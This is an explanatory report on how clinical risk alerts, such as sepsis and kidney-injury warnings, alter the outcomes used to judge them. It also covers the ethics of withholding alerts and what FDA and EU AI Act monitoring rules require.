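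A combined outcome can hide effects in opposite directions. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less progression of kidney injury but more dialysis, and with no reduction in deaths. The Yale trial's main outcome counted progression, dialysis and death as equivalent. If an alert prevented progression in 20 patients and led doctors to start dialysis in 20 others, that outcome would show no effect.

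A more specific alert may do better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested one for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes, according to *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), MDedge's report from the conference where Wilson presented the results.

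### More diagnoses and earlier antibiotics

The 2021 Yale trial also measured how alerts affect the recording of diagnoses, which few studies have done with randomisation. All patients in both groups met the same laboratory definition of kidney injury. Doctors added the diagnosis to the problem list for 70.0% of patients with a visible alert and 63.0% of the others, a difference of 7 percentage points (4.6 to 9.3). The alert included an option to add the diagnosis. If a team used these lists as the outcome when evaluating a kidney model, the alerts would raise the model's measured PPV even though no patient's kidneys were worse.

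Laboratory results are a better label, but alerts can affect them too. Staff measured creatinine again within 24 hours in 87.2% of patients with visible alerts and 85.2% of the others. A hospital can record that a kidney injury has worsened only if someone repeats the test, so the extra tests could have added a few recorded events to the alert group.

Sepsis alerts can also change the date assigned to the sepsis label. At MetroHealth Medical Center in Cleveland, doctors and pharmacists in the emergency department saw alerts from Epic's sepsis model for a random half of patients. RT Magazine reports that the alerts were hidden for the rest. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared 285 patients with visible alerts to 313 without them. The median time from arrival to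 antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it (p = 0.039). Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (median 24.1 days versus 22.5, p = 0.011).

If the first order for antibiotics sets the recorded onset of sepsis, the recorded onset at MetroHealth would have moved about 40 minutes earlier for a typical patient with a visible alert. A model that used to fire an hour before the recorded onset would then fire only 20 minutes before it, and a quality team might mistakenly conclude that the model had become slower at recognising sepsis.

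The trial is less informative about whether the alert changed the number of sepsis cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of trials and other studies, describes all 598 patients as having sepsis. If the researchers counted only patients diagnosed with sepsis, and visible alerts made doctors more likely to diagnose it, the alert group could include milder cases. The group sizes are not evidence of this, since chance alone often produces a split as uneven as 285 to 313.

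The same review describes a trial that randomised groups of patients at a hospital in Thailand. A machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, so the recorded onset could hardly have changed. Staff were already treating most patients quickly, which left the alert less room to affect either patients' care or the label.

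### How far the outcomes moved

Six of these studies compared deaths. The three that introduced alerts for whole hospitals, wards or units (Kaiser, the Saudi wards and the 74 American units) found fewer deaths with visible alerts. The three that randomised individual patients (Yale, Pennsylvania and the trial by Kollef and colleagues) found no clear difference.

Several things could explain this pattern. In the trials that randomised patients, staff may have applied what they learned from visible alerts to everyone. The studies of whole wards and hospitals were also far larger, so they could detect smaller effects. Two of the three null results concern kidney injury, for which doctors have little effective treatment. Some of the apparent benefit may also have come from differences between wards or between years, especially at Kaiser, where the order of the roll-out was hardly randomised.

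The table applies some of these effects to the example of a thousand patients, on the assumption that the flagged patients' risk changes by the same proportion as the outcome in the study.

| Effect of the alert on flagged patients' risk | PPV | Sensitivity | AUC | O:E, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 67% | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Halved, as in the original example | 20% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
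| Cut by 16%, like deaths at Kaiser | 34% | 63% | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Cut by 3%, like the main outcome at Yale's teaching hospitals | 39% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Raised by 49%, like the main outcome at Yale's non-teaching hospitals | 60% | 75% | 0.83 | 1.33 |

An effect the size of Kaiser's would be easy to mistake for ordinary variation. It lowers the AUC by 0.03, the same as the drop between CHARTWatch's silent and live periods, which its team described as consistent performance. At the limits of Kaiser's interval, the PPV would be 31% or 36%. Such an effect cannot explain a loss of calibration as large as EuroSCORE's, whose O:E ratio halved in a decade. If a hospital's alert resembles Kaiser's and its PPV falls from 40% to 20%, the team should suspect the model, the data or a change in the patients before it attributes the fall to care prompted by the alert.

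Retraining would also do less damage than in the simulation where the alert switched on and off from year to year. The retrained model would score the flagged patients at 34%, still above the 30% threshold, so the alert would stay on. But patients whose usual-care risk is between 30% and about 36% would fall below the threshold and lose their alerts.

The last row closely matches the harmful alert described at the start. Staff at the non-teaching hospitals who judged an alert by its PPV and AUC could have concluded that it was working unusually well.

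The estimated fall in deaths among CHARTWatch's alerted patients was about twice Kaiser's 16%, though far less certain, so 16% may not be the maximum for every alert. But Kaiser had rapid-response nurses on duty day and night with no other patients to look after, and remote nurses who checked that staff followed up each alert. An alert that only appears on a busy doctor's screen will probably change fewer outcomes, which would be consistent with Colacci's low estimate of how often CHARTWatch's alerts prevent deterioration.

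### Accuracy in the hidden group

None of these studies reports the model's calibration separately for visible and hidden alerts among its main results. This is understandable for the kidney alerts, which make no predictions, and for qSOFA, which counts warning signs without converting them into a probability. The Thai model does make predictions, but the review gives only a single AUC of 0.93 for it, without separate figures for patients whose clinicians saw the alert and patients whose clinicians did not.

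Silent trials, by contrast, measure the accuracy of alerts but not their effect. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that ran silently in a children's intensive-care unit and predicted critical deterioration, including cardiac arrest. It detected 8 of 10 cardiac arrests and almost twice as many deteriorations as the unit's existing warning tool, but only 4% of its individual alerts were followed by deterioration. The comparison may be unfair to the existing tool, because if staff acted on its warnings and prevented some deteriorations, those warnings would be counted as false alarms.

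Kaiser could have measured both the model's accuracy and the alerts' effect. The model gives a probability, and the 28,462 stays without a live alert are enough to estimate an event rate near 10% to within about half a percentage point, ignoring similarities between patients in the same hospital. The paper's main text instead reports an AUC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 49% for the model as a whole. For flagged patients, it reports death and admission to intensive care within 30 days, which can't be compared with a prediction about the next 12 hours.

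To separate the model's error from the effect of its alerts, Kaiser's researchers would need to count the events in the 12 hours after each patient first reached the threshold. They had already worked out when patients in both groups first reached it, using scores calculated afterwards from archived records.

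## Whether hospitals may withhold alerts, and what regulators ask

Kaiser had a comparison group because its hospitals turned on the alert one after another. A hospital where every clinician already sees the alert can create such a group only by hiding alerts for some patients, some of whom may come to harm.

### The case against and the case for

If an alert halves a 40% risk, hiding 80 alerts leads to about 16 events that staff would otherwise have prevented. The patients put at risk mostly don't benefit, because a patient with sepsis may be on the ward for only a week or two, and what the hospital learns about its model will help later patients. It would also be hard to tell a family that the software had flagged their father at noon and the hospital had chosen to hide the alert from staff.

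This calculation assumes the alert helps patients. Deaths fell after Kaiser's alerts, but the Yale kidney alerts made no overall difference and may have increased deaths at two hospitals. If an alert raises patients' risk from 40% to 60%, withholding 80 alerts prevents 16 events. A hospital that installed its alert without a trial can't tell whether withholding it would harm or protect patients.

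Patients whose alerts are hidden still get usual care, which is what everyone got before the hospital adopted the model and what patients at many other hospitals get now. Few people would say that those other hospitals are wronging their patients. The objection is that a hospital with a working model has a duty to use it. This objection is strong if good trials support the model but weak if nobody has tested it.

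If nobody can check a model, it may also fail for every patient. In the example of a thousand patients a year, permanently hiding 10% of the 200 alerts leads to 4 avoidable events a year, whereas retraining on altered outcomes led to 40 every second year. But the hospital could avoid that mistake by not retraining, and it would learn little from 20 hidden alerts a year. At that rate, it would need nearly four years to collect the 75 untreated patients that the simple control chart needed to detect a model predicting twice the true risk. Withholding too few alerts to check the model exposes patients to harm for no purpose, so permanently withholding some alerts is easier to defend across a large hospital network than on one ward.

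### When a hold-out set is defensible

With the UK's health service in mind, Chislett and colleagues apply four standard principles of medical ethics to hold-out sets: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people fairly.

A doctor who has an accurate risk score ought to use it for the patient in the room. But if every doctor does so, the next version of the score is trained on outcomes that their care has changed, and it becomes worse for everyone. A regulator considering the whole population would therefore withhold the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set, even though each doctor would want to see it.

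They argue that a hospital may not be justified in withholding a score from someone who could be seriously hurt without it, even if that person consents. But updating the model without a hold-out set can also cause harm, because the new model may underestimate the risk for patients who most need help.

It is less clear whether hold-out sets respect patients' choices. Held-out patients can still have any treatment, and doctors in the UK don't need a patient's consent to use a risk model. But a patient who knew the hospital could calculate a score would reasonably expect the doctor to have it. Chislett and colleagues therefore think hold-out sets may conflict with a doctor's duty to be truthful, and consent may be ethically necessary. But they recognise that asking for consent would probably produce an unrepresentative group and might be impractical.

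Fairness depends on how the hospital chooses the patients.

| Who goes without a score | Ethical advantage | Ethical objection |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patients, chosen at random | No social group bears more than its share, on average | Nobody has agreed to it |
| Whole hospitals or areas, chosen at random | Everyone treated in the same place gets the same standard of care | Care depends on where people live, and nobody has agreed to it |
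| Volunteers | They agree, and can change their minds | Groups that rarely volunteer get a less accurate model, and staff may put pressure on patients |

Chislett and colleagues conclude that a hospital can make a case for a hold-out set without consent if the predicted outcome poses no immediate, serious danger and the patients are not in a vulnerable state. Scotland's SPARRA score could qualify, because it predicts a year ahead and is only one of many things a GP considers. Chislett and colleagues reject a hold-out set for Epic's sepsis model, which updates its predictions every 15 minutes for people who are in hospital and may need life-saving treatment. They say withholding those scores would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

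This rule allows withholding scores mainly where an inaccurate score does the least damage. The researchers acknowledge that the more a patient could lose by having no score, the more harm a bad score can do. They add that every option (never updating the model, updating it on altered outcomes, or keeping a hold-out set) violates some principle, so violating one cannot be enough to rule out a method.

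Their verdict on the Epic model seems to conflict with the MetroHealth trial, which hid that model's sepsis alerts for a random half of patients in an emergency department. The cases differ in what doctors knew. Ethicists usually accept randomisation when there is clinical equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a hold-out set normally lacks this justification, because a hospital has no reason to use a score that doesn't help, and there is no equipoise about withholding one that does. They allow an exception when a model is new and nobody has yet established its effect.

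That exception should probably be wider. One independent test found the Epic model much less accurate than Epic had reported, so a hospital using it could be unsure whether its alerts helped. A hospital may also have reason to doubt that an alert still works several years after a good trial. Chislett and colleagues' argument is most convincing for an alert with strong, recent evidence of benefit in similar patients.

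### Ways to reduce the burden

One compromise is to randomise only while the benefit is uncertain, as in the short randomised launch that Leuchter and colleagues proposed. The hospital would stop withholding alerts once it knew whether they helped, and start again only after a change that put the benefit in doubt, such as a new version of the model, a new treatment or a different records system. However, gradual drift between these periods could go unnoticed.

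The hospital could also withhold alerts only near the threshold, as in the tie-breaker design. In the earlier calibration example, withholding 80 alerts at a score of 20% would lead to about 3 avoidable events, but it would not test the model at the highest scores.

Stopping rules limit the harm of withholding an alert that turns out to work well. An independent committee reviews the results on planned dates and ends the withholding if the benefit is clear. Because it reviews them more than once, it needs a stricter standard of proof than it would for a single review. It should also examine each hospital separately, which the Yale trial's safety board did not do. Once the withholding ends, hospitals can no longer collect outcomes unaffected by the alert, so stopping rules suit a test of benefit better than permanent monitoring.

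The least harmful option is to use delays that would happen anyway. If Kaiser had drawn lots for the whole order of its roll-out, the comparison would have been fairer, and no more patients would have gone without the alert. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced a model for emergency admissions in this way. A single ward can make a similar comparison when it is short of staff. If a response team can visit 10 patients a day and the model flags 14, four will go without a visit regardless. The team could visit the patients at highest risk first and draw lots among those with similar scores for the last few places.

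### Research or quality improvement

In the United States, the main federal rule on research with human subjects defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that hides some alerts only to check its own model may be able to classify the project as quality improvement, in which case the rule requires neither ethics board review nor consent. If the hospital hides them to find out whether such alerts work in general, the project is research.

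A board can waive consent for research if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. Whether withholding an alert poses minimal risk depends on which care the board compares it with. A patient whose alert is withheld faces no added risk compared with care before the model, but the patient in the running example faces an extra 20 percentage points of risk compared with the care the hospital now gives everyone else. A board that makes the second comparison could not reasonably call the risk minimal.

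In the UK, by contrast, the Health Research Authority's decision tool treats randomising participants to different groups as a sign of research, so a hospital there would find it harder to present withholding alerts at random as routine evaluation.

Chislett and colleagues describe hold-out sets as a way to keep a model accurate, not to gain knowledge. Under the American definition, that purpose suggests the work is quality improvement, which receives less outside scrutiny. But a patient whose alert is withheld faces the same danger whatever the hospital calls the project. A hospital that relies on the quality-improvement label would still do well to ask for independent review and to tell patients in general terms that it sometimes withholds alerts.

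### What the US regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026, but that hospitals also use many AI systems the agency does not regulate. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that one test for software that supports doctors' decisions is whether the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

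Once a device is on sale, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause them. Price notes that these reports cover recognised failures, not how well a device performs overall. He cites a study in which five devices accounted for 98% of the reports about AI devices, and most reports described the problem only as "malfunction".

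Such reports are unlikely to reveal either error that contamination causes. An effective alert that looks inaccurate injures nobody, so there is nothing to report. A death caused by a self-fulfilling prediction may also go unreported, because nobody recognises it as a failure.

FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, advises that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. But *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (Lenz, 2025) explains that most of this is voluntary. A device cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that it is equivalent to an existing device, needs a plan only if FDA has set a special requirement for that type of device. FDA may require a plan for a new type of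 device, or make one a condition of approval for devices that go through its full approval process.

The document was still a draft in July 2026, and FDA has listed the final version among its lower-priority guidance. Because the document is non-binding, it can't oblige anyone to separate a model's errors from the effects of treatment. FDA could make this a special requirement for a particular type of device.

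In September 2025, FDA asked the public 15 questions in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), including which measures people use, where their data come from, what should trigger a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. It did not ask how to judge a prediction when treatment prompted by that prediction has changed the outcome. The closest question was about how clinicians' use of a device influences its performance over time. Price similarly notes that clinicians may change their behaviour in response to an AI system. FDA described the document as a request for early feedback, not as guidance.

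A manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan to FDA, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the final guidance on these plans, from August 2025, as non-binding recommendations.

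In the earlier example where retraining turned the alert off every second year, each new model was perfectly calibrated on the records used to fit it. If such a plan required only good calibration on recent records, it would have allowed every harmful update. A safer plan would test each update on patients whose care the model had not influenced. Price reports that FDA has not yet authorised any device that changes its own parameters automatically, so for now manufacturers can check each update before release.

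FDA's latest paper on the subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, appeared in August 2026 and is open for comment until 19 October. It concerns generative AI, which produces text or other content, and is not guidance either. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. If FDA took that approach to risk alerts, distorted outcomes would matter more, because approval would depend more on data that the alerts had changed.

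Some of the monitoring methods in the paper would partly avoid the problem. Retesting a device on a fixed set of old cases uses outcomes that its alerts could not have altered, but it can't detect changes in the patients. Clinicians can also review a sample of alerts and judge whether each was reasonable given the information available at the time. If they aren't told the outcomes, their judgment would not depend on whether treatment prevented the event, but it would not show how often the event would have happened without treatment.

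### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. If a system continues to learn after going into use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such loop.

This wording fits some kinds of contamination better than others. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, false alarms came true and were used to train the next model, which is a clear case of biased output returning as input. When a correct alert prevents an event, the original output is unbiased, and the bias appears only in the next model, which is trained on data that make the patient look as if they were never in danger. A court or regulator could read the article broadly enough to include this,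 but its text does not mention treatment. The article also applies only to systems that keep learning, so it does not cover a fixed model whose alerts make its own accuracy figures misleading.

Article 72 applies to fixed models too. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, which could include a kidney alert that changes the outcomes a mortality model predicts. But the article does not specify how to measure accuracy when care has changed the outcome. One could argue that the duty to check implies a duty to correct for treatment, because a provider can't properly check accuracy against outcomes that treatment has changed, but this second duty is not explicit.

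These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, a group that has included medical devices.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and developers must state that level in the instructions for use. If a developer states the accuracy measured before deployment and a hospital compares it with outcomes recorded afterwards, a model whose alerts prompt care that prevents events will appear less accurate than stated.

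### How an accuracy threshold can retire a working model

A hospital might adopt a policy of switching off any model whose PPV falls below 25%. The rule is simple and easy to audit, and it would catch many models that had really decayed. The table shows the result of applying this rule to the alert in the thousand-patient example, where the model is correct in every row.

| What happens after an alert | PPV | Change in events per year | Decision under the policy |
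|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore every alert | 40% | None | Keep |
| Staff treat half of the flagged patients | 30% | 20 fewer | Keep |
| Staff treat 80% | 24% | 32 fewer | Switch off |
| Staff treat all of them | 20% | 40 fewer | Switch off |
| Staff respond in a way that raises the risk to 60% | 60% | 40 more | Keep |

A hospital that switched off an alert whenever its positive predictive value (PPV) fell below a limit would keep the alert while staff ignored it or while it harmed patients, and switch it off once it was protecting the most patients. Training nurses to respond to more alerts could by itself push the PPV below the limit. A vendor whose contract guaranteed a minimum PPV would be more likely to meet it if staff ignored the alerts.

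If the hospital switched off the alert but kept the software running silently, the PPV would return to 40% and the model would appear to be fixed, because it would again meet the standard. If a committee then switched the alert back on, the cycle from the retraining example would repeat, even though nobody had retrained the model.

A better policy would apply the limit to patients whose care the alert had not changed. These could be patients whose alerts were withheld or, with stronger assumptions, flagged patients whom staff left untreated. A minimum NPV is also safer than a minimum PPV where the model affects care only through its alerts, though NPV doesn't measure whether the alerts are right.

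If a hospital has only ordinary outcomes to go on, it should investigate a PPV below the limit instead of automatically retiring the model. Staff can check for broken data feeds, changes in the patients and changes in how often clinicians act on alerts. If they still can't tell whether the model has failed or is preventing events, they don't know whether the alert helps. Such uncertainty is the usual ethical justification for randomising, so the hospital would have grounds to withhold some alerts at random for a short period, with a stopping rule, before deciding whether to switch off the rest.
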